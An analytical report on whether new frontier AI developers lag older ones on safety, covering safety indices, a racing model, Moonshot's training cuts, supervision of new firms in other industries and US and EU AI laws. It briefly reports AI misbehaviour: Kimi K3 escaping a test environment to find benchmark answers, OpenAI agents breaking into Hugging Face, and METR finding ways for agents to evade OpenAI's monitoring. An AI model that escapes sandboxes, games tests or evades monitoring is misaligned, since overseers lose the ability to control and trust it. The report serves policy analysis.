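Among companies outside the Forum, the start-ups trail by 2.5 percentage points, which is less than one indicator. Joining the Forum did not necessarily make its members more careful, since companies that already published a lot may have been more willing to join. The table shows that two groups of very different ages can behave almost identically. It can't show whether new entrants lag, because xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot never made these commitments.

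The study's text gives Adobe a score of 36.7%, but the averages for Adobe's groups are correct only if it scored 50%. At 36.7%, the companies outside the Forum would average 39.3% instead of 40.7%, and the September signatories 42.9% instead of 44.6%. The calculations here use 50%. With the lower score, the 2.5-point gap among companies outside the Forum would shrink to less than one point.

The other discrepancy is in the average score for weight security, which is 17% in the study's abstract and 22.9% in its main text. The commitment has three indicators, so the sixteen companies could earn 48 points in total. Eleven companies earned no points and none earned all three, so the total was at most ten points, or 20.8%, which rules out the 22.9% figure. The 17% figure matches the companies' scores, which were two points each for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and one each for Amazon and Google.

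On those figures, the four start-ups earned two of twelve possible points and the older companies six of thirty-six, or 16.7% in both cases. This is the closest thing to a comparison of security debt by age, and it shows no difference. But it is based on only eight points, all for what companies were willing to disclose. Wiz's scan of AI companies' code can't show whether newer firms do worse, because it had no comparison group of older ones.

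The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies did best on commitments to label AI-made content, for instance with watermarks. But Wang and colleagues gave full marks on these commitments to eight of the sixteen companies even though they made no audio or image models. The eight included three of the four start-ups and five of the twelve older companies. Removing the four indicators for these commitments lowers the start-ups' average to 42% and the older companies' to 49%, so the gap between them hardly changes.

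The table below gives the rank correlation between age and score for each set of data.

| Scores | Companies | Correlation (positive if older firms do better) |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 9 | 0.53 |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | 8 | −0.23 |
| SaferAI, published frameworks only | 12 | −0.01 |
| SaferAI, with 0% for six signatories that published nothing | 18 | 0.49 |
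| White House commitments | 16 | 0.12 |

The correlations between company age and score are strongest where the data includes companies that publish little or nothing. Younger companies are more likely to be missing from the public record, but those that appear in it score about as well as older ones.

### What else could explain the gap

Nationality can't be the whole explanation, because the July index places xAI below the other American-owned companies and DeepSeek below its two Chinese rivals. But in December, xAI was ahead of Meta and DeepSeek was ahead of Alibaba. Chinese companies also miss some chances to earn credit, such as the voluntary reporting scheme run by the G7 group of rich democracies. The Future of Life Institute tries to correct for this by explaining Chinese law to its reviewers.

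Money alone does not prevent a developer from lagging on safety. Meta and Alibaba are among the world's richest technology companies, and Apple came last in the White House study. Money may still be necessary, since small developers such as Cohere and Magic finished near the bottom of SaferAI's ranking. None of the three data sets includes safety budgets, so nobody outside the companies can reliably separate the effect of being new from the effect of having little money.

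The five companies that returned the Institute's survey took the first five places in July. This is partly because returning the survey counts as one of the 37 indicators and the answers supply evidence for others. Going by the published letter grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral would still come last without the information-sharing area. But reviewers also relied on company publications in most of the other areas, so these low ranks may still partly reflect how little the companies disclose.

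**Leadership priorities.** This explanation is appealing but hard to test, because most of the evidence about leaders' priorities is the same conduct that earned the grades. Public statements are a poor substitute. Z.ai's chief executive was the only one from the nine companies to sign an October 2025 call to ban superintelligence development until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it, yet Z.ai had no published safety framework and got a D−.

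Specific decisions are better evidence of priorities. SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while no other company got more than 25% and most got nothing. A company can appoint such a person in its first year. Anthropic's example shows that a young company can do this work, so youth is at most a partial excuse for the others. By contrast, the Institute's reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

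A developer's distance from the frontier fits the grades better than its age does, because Anthropic is no longer an exception. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models and hold the first three places in the index. DeepSeek did not have a model among the ten best when the Institute chose its companies in April 2026. Leaders may score higher because their models are more dangerous, which gives them more to test, and because they earn enough to pay for the testing, or the companies behind them may be skipping safety work to catch up.

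### A model of racing developers

*Racing to the Precipice* gives a mathematical version of the idea that those who are behind take more risks. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated the paper in 2013, when they were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

In their model, several teams race to build a transformative AI system. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's score. The winner's system is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. The parameter *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at *e* = 1, it considers losing as bad as the disaster.

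Suppose each team knows its own capability but not those of its rivals. With *n* teams, and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere in a moderate range starting at zero, the best choice for each is

*s* = *c* ÷ (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)).

Safety is proportional to capability, so the weakest team is the least careful. More rivals or more enmity makes every team less careful. With three teams, full enmity and capabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the safety levels are 0.27, 0.20 and 0.10. The strongest team still wins, and the chance of disaster is 73%.

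Now suppose every team's capabilities are public. If the leader is too careful, the second team can overtake it by dropping its own precautions. The leader therefore sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. In the example the lead is 0.2, so the leader chooses 0.2 and the second team chooses 0. The chance of disaster rises to 80%. The race is more dangerous because the teams know more about one another, a result that surprised the three researchers.

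The model predicts that companies that are behind will take less care, whatever their age, which roughly matches the July grades. It also predicts that a leader will take less care as its lead shrinks. If the model is right, a regulator should worry most about a developer just behind the leader, because that company has the most to gain from dropping a precaution.

Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic. It assumes one race with one winner, but the third-best developer today can earn billions. It also assumes that only the winner's system can do harm, but a model from a company far behind can still help somebody break into a hospital's computers. Finally, it assumes that a team gains nothing from safety except a lower chance of disaster, but companies lose customers after data leaks, and some large buyers ask for test results before they sign. Each such buyer slightly reduces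 the disadvantage of being cautious, so the model is better at describing what happens without outside pressure than at showing what must happen.

### Moonshot's decision to limit its own model

In October 2026, Moonshot, a new entrant from Beijing, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the race model would not predict. Moonshot regards the model, which has about three trillion parameters, as its most capable open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin (2026) gives the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit flaws in real software, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

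| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts put Moonshot's model below DeepSeek's on a test where it would otherwise have scored higher. Companies sell models partly on their software skills, so a lower score on a related test is a real sacrifice. The method also suits an open-weight developer, because users who remove a model's refusals must still supply any knowledge it never learned.

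However, Moonshot's cuts removed only about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's improvement over its predecessor. The model gained 47.7 percentage points instead of 57.2, and still solved more than twice as many tasks as the previous one. The release arguably made hacking easier for anyone with enough hardware, though by less than it would have without the cuts.

Moonshot also had its own reasons to look careful. Its earlier model had escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, and the White House had accused the company in July of using banned chips. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in government tests. Moonshot has since published K3's weights as well.

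A company that limits its model under pressure has still limited it, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it acted from conscience or self-interest. The episode shows that a new entrant trying to catch up can choose to give up some performance. It can't show that Moonshot's safety work is good overall, because it is one decision in one area of risk. None of the three sets of scores covers Moonshot, so the decision would not appear in any of them.

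### Retreats and gaps at established developers

The gap between new and established developers also depends on the standards of the established ones, and some of the leaders have lowered theirs. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous level. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if rivals behave differently. The reviewers thought Google DeepMind had in effect voided its pledge, and one judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

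This is roughly what the race model predicts for leaders whose rivals are close. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI want a slowdown or pause to remain possible, and the head of Google DeepMind favours one. All three made this conditional on other well-funded companies in the United States and China stopping at the same time, under terms that outsiders could verify. They did not define what would trigger the pause or who would decide when it ended.

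Comparing old and new companies by counting broken or weakened pledges would still be unfair, because a company like DeepSeek, which never published a framework, has none to weaken. The four companies that retreated also kept most of the rest of their frameworks, and the three leaders' overall scores fell by less than a tenth of a point between December and July. xAI's and DeepSeek's scores each fell by more than half a point over the same period, so these two new entrants fell further behind the leaders. Some of that change may come from the new indicators and a new panel member.

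High scores do not guarantee sound practice either. The public records of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the top of the July index, had made them look better than they were. In October 2026, METR published reviews of OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents and of Anthropic's case that its models pose little risk. METR found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. Examples withheld from the public led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

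Both companies let METR see evidence that the public could not, which counts in their favour. Disclosure bias would make it unfair to compare them with an unreviewed company. A customer or regulator should ask xAI or Mistral for an equally deep review before taking a lack of known monitoring gaps as a good sign.

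## How trucking, banking and aviation supervise new firms

Too few companies develop frontier AI to show whether being new in itself causes a developer to lag in security and safety. Far more firms have entered trucking, banking and aviation, so regulators there could compare new firms with old ones, and several set up extra supervision for the new ones.

### Trucking: start first, pass an audit later

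In the United States, a new truck or bus company can start work before anyone has inspected it. It registers with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) and in some cases applies for operating authority. The agency then monitors the company for 18 months through roadside inspections and a safety audit, according to FMCSA's *New Entrant Safety Assurance Program*. Current federal regulations (eCFR) require the audit within 12 months of registration, or within 120 days if the company carries passengers.

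FMCSA's *New Entrant Safety Assurance Process* (2008) lists 16 essential regulations, and a company that breaks any of them fails automatically. For example, it fails if it has no drug-testing programme, lacks the required insurance or keeps no records of drivers' hours. A company that fails must correct its safety management or lose its registration. Some owners try to escape their record by registering again as a new company. FMCSA calls these companies "chameleon carriers" and can fine them or order them off the road.

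Federal investigators or state officers carry out the audits. In Oklahoma, state troopers and civilian investigators conduct them with a federal grant and impose no fines, according to the Oklahoma Department of Public Safety's *New Entrant*. A new company's main expense in an audit is therefore its own staff time.

The case for treating new carriers separately goes back to 1988, when researchers found that new trucking companies crashed more often than experienced ones and were less likely to follow safety rules. Truckinginfo's *Study shows safety learning curve for new carriers* reports that a 1998 federal study found far more violations among companies with less than two years' experience.

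New carriers still crash more often than established ones after completing the programme. FMCSA compared companies that graduated between 2015 and 2020 with randomly chosen established companies of similar size. In the two years after graduation, the newer companies had twice as many crashes per 100 vehicles and nearly twice as many fatal ones, according to FreightWaves' *Crash data involving new truck, bus drivers getting worse*. Small size can't explain the difference because the two groups were similar in size, but new companies might drive each truck further, which would raise their crashes per vehicle.

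This comparison shows that a company can pass the audit and still be considerably more dangerous than an older one. The programme may still be useful, because new carriers might crash even more without it.

FMCSA's *New Entrant Training and Testing* (2024) reports that new entrants' share of fatal truck and bus crashes rose from 4.6% in 2017 to 7.4% in 2022. This is weaker evidence, because the number of new companies also grew. Registrations doubled from 8,500 a month in 2019 to 17,000 in 2021, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA data shows rise in crash rates among new-entrant carriers*.

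### American banks: closer supervision for three years, then seven, then three

A new American bank has to satisfy regulators before it opens. It submits a business plan, three years of financial projections and the names of its managers and directors, as the law firm Gordon Feinblatt's *Maryland Legal Alert for Financial Services* (2026) describes. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures customers' deposits, then considers seven factors set by law, including the bank's capital and its managers' character. Examiners also inspect the bank at least 30 days before it opens, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC Announces New Deposit Insurance Application Process*.

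For a set period after opening, a new bank must hold more capital than an older one and undergo more frequent examinations. This period lasted three years until August 2009, when FDIC (2009) extended it to seven for the state-chartered banks the agency supervises directly. Examiners would make a limited visit within six months of opening, a full one within twelve, and another full one every year until the seventh. A bank also needed the FDIC's approval before making any major change to its business plan.

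The FDIC acted because young banks were failing unusually often, mostly between their fourth and seventh years. American Banker's *New-Bank Probation Extended, Intensified* reported that more than a quarter of the 81 banks that had failed so far in 2009 were chartered after 2000. According to the trade association ICBA (2016), about 100 new banks had opened each year since 1990, so perhaps 900 dated from 2001 to 2009. The FDIC still insured 6,270 institutions in 2015, after years of closures and mergers, so those 900 were probably no more than a seventh of the total in 2009. On this rough estimate, the newer banks failed about twice as often as older ones.

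The failures may have come when they did because closer supervision kept young banks out of trouble for three years, or because their bad loans took longer than that to go wrong. The FDIC noted that problems in new loans can stay hidden until a downturn. It also found that troubled new banks tended to have grown rapidly, departed from their approved plans or relied on outside partners with little oversight.

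The FDIC returned probation for new banks to three years, saying that newer rules for all banks now served the same purpose (FDIC, 2016). Its chairman also said that applications had fallen to very few, as reported in American Banker's *FDIC to slash probation time for new banks*. The longer probation probably wasn't the main reason, because the decline began decades earlier, according to research cited in Sanneh's *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back* (2026). Applications didn't recover much after the change either, as fewer than six new banks a year have opened since 2010, according to PYMNTS's *New Community Banks Face a $20 Million Starting Line* (2026).

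Opening a bank takes substantial capital. Regulators required one new community bank to start with $20 million, and it raised about $27 million. Unlike a fee, that money still belongs to the bank, but the founders have to raise it before they have any customers.

The FDIC is now trying to help new banks enter the market faster. Under its *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026), an applicant that meets the requirements gets a contingent authorisation within 120 days. The applicant then has up to 12 months to supply further information, finish organising the bank and obtain approval.

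### British banks: a licence with a £50,000 limit

Britain lets a new bank get its licence before its systems are finished, but keeps it very small in the meantime. During this optional "mobilisation" stage, which normally lasts up to 12 months, the bank can hold no more than £50,000 in total deposits. The Bank of England sets out what must be ready when the stage begins and when it ends.

| | To enter mobilisation | To leave it |
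|---|---|---|
| Capital | Enough for the restricted business | Enough for the full business |
| Leadership | A chair, a chief executive and one other executive | All key senior managers, and usually at least two independent directors |
| Risk controls | Nearly final, with the necessary controls working | Fully developed |
| Computer systems | An outline of how the bank will build and test them | Fully developed |
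| Policies and procedures | A plan for writing them | Fully developed |

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, receives the new bank's board papers every month. If the bank doesn't complete mobilisation in time, the PRA can remove its licence. During mobilisation, the bank usually needs less capital than one that is fully open, and it can raise money more easily because it already has a licence. But it has to pay staff and build computer systems while earning almost nothing, and new banks often underestimate how long the systems will take.

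Supervision continues to tighten after mobilisation. The PRA expects a new bank to have about two independent directors at the start, three by the third year and an independent majority by the fifth. Risk controls can be untested at first but should be mature after five years. In 2013 British regulators stopped demanding extra capital from banks just because they were new. The PRA accepts that some young banks will fail, because a small bank can usually close without harming the wider financial system.

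Revolut was already large when it used a route designed for small companies. It had more than nine million British customers for its other financial services when it announced its restricted licence on 25 July 2024 (Revolut, 2024). It left mobilisation almost twenty months later, on 11 March 2026. Revolut blamed its size for the delay, but Reuters' *Revolut gets full UK banking licence after years-long wait* (2026) relays an earlier report that regulators doubted whether its risk controls could keep up with its growth abroad. The limit applied only to the new bank, so Revolut's existing business could keep growing while it waited.

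The Bank of London left mobilisation by deceiving the regulator. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2026), the bank had to prove in January 2023 that it held £38 million in capital. The PRA asked for a bank statement, but an executive sent a statement of a law firm's client account instead. The mobilisation restrictions ended on 3 February, but £20.5 million of the money didn't reach the bank until 28 February. A second statement, showing £10 million for the parent company, was forged. The PRA set the penalty at £12 million, then cut it to £2 million because the companies could not afford more.

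### Airlines and the ValuJet crash

American airlines need two approvals before their first flight. The Department of Transportation checks an airline's managers, finances and willingness to follow rules, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks its aircraft, manuals, facilities and staff. The airline must pay for all of these before it sells a ticket. FAA inspectors monitor it once it is flying.

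In the early 1990s, the FAA's national guidelines treated new and established airlines alike. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined whether this was wise. Its report *Aviation Safety* (1996) compared airlines in their first five years with older ones.

| Events per 100,000 departures, 1990–1994 | New airlines | Established airlines |
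|---|---|---|
| Accidents, all airlines | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Accidents, large airlines | 1.35 | 0.30 |
| Accidents, commuter airlines | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Less serious incidents, all airlines | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| FAA enforcement actions, all airlines | 14.8 | 7.3 |

The accident figures are less reliable than the incident figures because new airlines had only 13 accidents in total, compared with 176 incidents. GAO's incident counts and rates imply that the new large airlines made about 296,000 departures, so their accident rate of 1.35 per 100,000 departures represents four accidents. If they had the same accident rate as established airlines, the chance of four or more accidents would be about one in eighty.

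In their first year, new commuter airlines had about as many incidents per departure as established ones, but by the third year they had twice as many. FAA officials suggested that fleets had grown faster than airlines could train staff and maintain aircraft. Ten of the 29 new large airlines accounted for 74% of the enforcement actions against that group, while eight had none.

The airline ValuJet kept expanding during the year and a half in which inspectors saw serious problems. It grew from 2 aircraft in October 1993 to 47 about two years later. The FAA found 35 violations in October 1994 and fined it $8,500 for the two most serious. An inspection in September 1995 found 58 more. A special review had listed 130 findings by 6 May 1996, and five days later a ValuJet aircraft crashed, killing all 110 people on board.

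ValuJet agreed to stop flying that June. When the FAA let it return in September, the airline could start with up to nine aircraft and add up to six more over the following days. A similar limit in 1994 would have given ValuJet time to fix its maintenance problems before it grew.

An FAA review after the crash recommended closer surveillance of new airlines for at least five years. According to GAO, the FAA also set up a national team to help local offices examine new airlines before they began flying and during their first year. The FAA planned tailored inspections for new airlines under a redesigned system, but progress was slow. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2005) found that the system covered only 16 airlines, while 99 other passenger airlines were still under older processes.

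### What carries over to AI developers

An AI regulator can't copy the statistical case for treating new firms separately, because there are too few AI developers. If seven new developers each had a 20% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and six established ones each had a 10% chance, the new group would still have no more breached companies than the established group in about four years out of ten. Rules for new AI developers therefore have to be based on what inspectors find at each company and how much damage a failure could do.

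The small number of frontier AI developers makes thorough inspection easier. FMCSA has to process thousands of companies a month, which is partly why it can accept an audit based on documents. An AI regulator with a handful of new developers could spend weeks at each one, but it would need inspectors who understand the work. Even the FAA had some inspectors who had not trained on the aircraft they inspected.

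Auditing companies after they start operating, as trucking does, is the worst fit of the three for AI developers. A truck crash doesn't make the company's other trucks more dangerous, but someone who steals a model's weights can copy and use them indefinitely, so an audit twelve months after the company starts could come too late. Mistral's "Miqu" model leaked before the company was a year old. The airline and banking systems are better suited to protecting weights because they require some checks before a company can do much harm.

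Britain's £50,000 limit on a new bank's deposits works because it caps how much customers could lose. A limit on an AI developer's users would reduce how many people's conversations could be exposed, but it would do little to prevent theft of the weights, since a company with no customers can still hold a dangerous model. Phased requirements for AI would therefore also need to limit the models a company may train, or the copies it may keep, until its security is ready.

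Automatic failures do not require statistics either. An inspector can establish that a trucking company has no insurance without knowing the average crash rate, and can likewise establish that a developer has no list of who can read its weights. Such findings are hard to dispute, but the crash rates of companies that passed FMCSA's audit suggest that these checks miss a lot. They would work better for checking the most basic controls than for judging whether a model is safe to release.

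Evidence from airlines and banks is also a reason not to rely on one early inspection. Incidents at new commuter airlines peaked in the third year, and most of the young banks that failed did so between the fourth and seventh years. In both industries, regulators linked some of these problems to rapid growth. In 1986, GAO reported that many of the airlines the FAA had picked for in-depth inspection had recently expanded or changed their operations, contracted out a lot of maintenance, or lacked internal audits. These findings support inspecting a developer again whenever its staff or computing power doubles, whatever its age.

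A regulator would also have to define "new" carefully. The FDIC generally exempted new banks owned by qualifying existing banking groups from its seven-year rules, on the reasonable assumption that a parent company can provide experience. An AI regulator might do the same for a new laboratory inside an established developer, provided the parent's controls covered it in practice. It would also need a rule to stop a developer with a bad record from starting again under another name, as chameleon carriers do in trucking.

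A regulator should get the evidence for lifting a limit directly from its source. The Bank of London's forged statement would have been much less useful to the bank if the PRA had asked the law firm what the account held. Similarly, an inspector of an AI company should watch staff export the access logs instead of accepting a report the company has prepared.

Entry requirements could still protect established companies from competition, but money is less of an obstacle for frontier AI developers than for community banks. The $20 million required of the new American bank is about a quarter of the $78 million reported for training GPT-4. Delay could be more damaging, because a developer that waits six months for an inspector may release a model that is already out of date. A deadline like the FDIC's, which requires a first answer within 120 days, would reduce that risk.

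Finally, focusing on new firms can leave too few inspectors for established ones. In 1987 GAO found that the FAA had cut its inspection force and concentrated on certifying new airlines, at the expense of regular inspections of existing ones. New carriers were involved in only 7.4% of fatal truck and bus crashes in 2022, even after years of growth in their share. A regulator that inspected only new AI developers would not have inspected OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

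## Working out which new developers the law reaches

Under the main AI laws in the United States and Europe, a developer's duties depend on how much computation it used, how much it earned, where people use its model and whether it has released that model. The developer's age is not a factor, whereas a new bank faces extra rules because it is new. Computation is the best thing to check first for a new entrant, because a company below the computation threshold usually has few other duties.

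### Computation, revenue, market and release

The laws count the floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to train a model. A common estimate is six operations for every parameter in use and every token, a word or piece of a word, in the training data. A model that uses 200 billion parameters at a time and trains on 50 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the European Union's main threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ set by California, New York and Illinois. DeepSeek's V3, the basis for its R1 model, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the same estimate, about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

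Revenue matters mainly in the three American states, where it determines whether a developer must make a few basic disclosures or publish and follow a safety framework.

A foreign company may not expect to be covered by the laws of the places where its models are used. New York's law, *S. 8828*, covers models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. An open-weight model from Beijing could meet that test once someone runs it there, though New York would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. The EU's rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based.

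Some duties start with training, and others only at release. In California, a company that trains a very large model and keeps it for its own use doesn't have to produce a transparency report, because that duty begins when outsiders get access. It still has to report serious incidents. The distinction matters because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

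### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, however capable the model turns out to be. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which train a model further after the original run. A company that intends to pass 10²⁶ is covered from the first day of training.

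A start-up that fine-tunes another company's model probably doesn't have to count the computing power the original developer used. The law's test is how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that each company counts only its own. The definition of a frontier model is less clear on this point, so a company building on a very large open-weight model should get legal advice.

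Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions, but it doesn't have to mention safety tests. Frontier developers also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or punish staff in safety roles who report serious dangers to the authorities.

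They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But few events qualify:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to the model weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
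- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A developer therefore doesn't have to report a thief who copies its weights and does nothing with them. The intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company as the last item describes. An inspector can't treat a lack of reports to California as evidence that a developer's security is sound.

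The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Money from investors doesn't count. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A new laboratory inside Meta would therefore count as large from the start. Since xAI merged with SpaceX, rocket and satellite revenue also counts towards the threshold for Grok's developer.

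A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it tests for catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages the internal use of its models. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. It must also summarise its risk assessments in its transparency reports and describe how far outsiders took part. It must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

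The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its framework. If xAI exceeded its published limit on dishonesty today, as it did in August 2025, it could be fined. The penalty also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. xAI dropped its limits five months after the law took effect, though not necessarily for that reason.

The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A frontier developer with less revenue still breaks the law if it skips its transparency report or hides an incident, but it faces no fine under that clause. Employees can sue a company of any size over retaliation, and such suits may be the most practical way to enforce the law against a smaller developer.

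### What California took out of the bill

SB 53 was stricter before its final amendments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to cases where someone was harmed.

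The final law omits a proposed power for the attorney general to adjust which developers it covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. In the law's opening findings, lawmakers acknowledge that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that this may require further legislation.

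### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The final version uses California's thresholds for computation and revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

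Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The table draws on the text of the laws and on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
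| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if danger is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Large developers must register | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit of large developers | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine for main violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

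California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, starting when they discover it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which can start once the developer has learned enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If a company's teams each hold part of the evidence, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face intrusion, the 72 hours could start before anyone has put the parts together.

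In Illinois, the auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee must not depend on the result. It gets access to unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, including whether named senior staff have the power to carry them out. The developer publishes a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The published version would give outsiders some of the information about safety staff that companies now withhold. But the auditor checks compliance with the law and the company's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still get a good report.

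Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of suitable auditors, since accountants rarely understand AI safety and AI researchers rarely have audit experience. A new developer may have more trouble finding an auditor than an established developer that can offer years of repeat business.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Coverage under the EU's AI Act depends much less on revenue. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

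*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, lists four extra duties for developers of these models: model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. Developers of smaller general-purpose models, starting at roughly 10²³ training operations, need only technical documentation and a copyright policy. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

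The four duties are broadly worded, so a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks, report on each model, and set a security goal that covers insiders and outside attackers other than states. The Code generally requires outside evaluation, but a company can skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe or if the company can't find qualified evaluators.

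Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day rule is important for security debt because a breach can be reportable even if nobody is hurt.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the signatories listed that August. Companies that haven't signed still have the same duties, but they have to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

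The Code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies, which EU rules define as having fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million on the balance sheet. The same applies to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and either no more than €150 million in turnover or no more than €129 million on the balance sheet. Both groups can ask the AI Office for help, for example in arranging outside evaluation, but all four duties still apply to them. This seems a sensible way to treat a small developer with a powerful model, since having fewer staff doesn't make the model less dangerous.

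The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million for any company with less than €500 million in turnover, so a small developer can be fined a larger share of its turnover than a big one.

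### Bills before Congress

No federal law yet imposes comparable duties. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review of new frontier models before release. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CSIS mentions no agreements with other new entrants.

The main proposal in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader package, the Great American AI Act. The bill uses the 10²⁶ threshold and lets officials adjust it by rule.

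The FRONTIER Act's requirements would increase with the size of the developer. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, including the cybersecurity of their model weights, and the very largest would also have to hire outside verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). The bill also aims to replace differing state rules with a national standard (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). If it overrode the state laws, a new developer's duties would depend on how Congress defined each size category.

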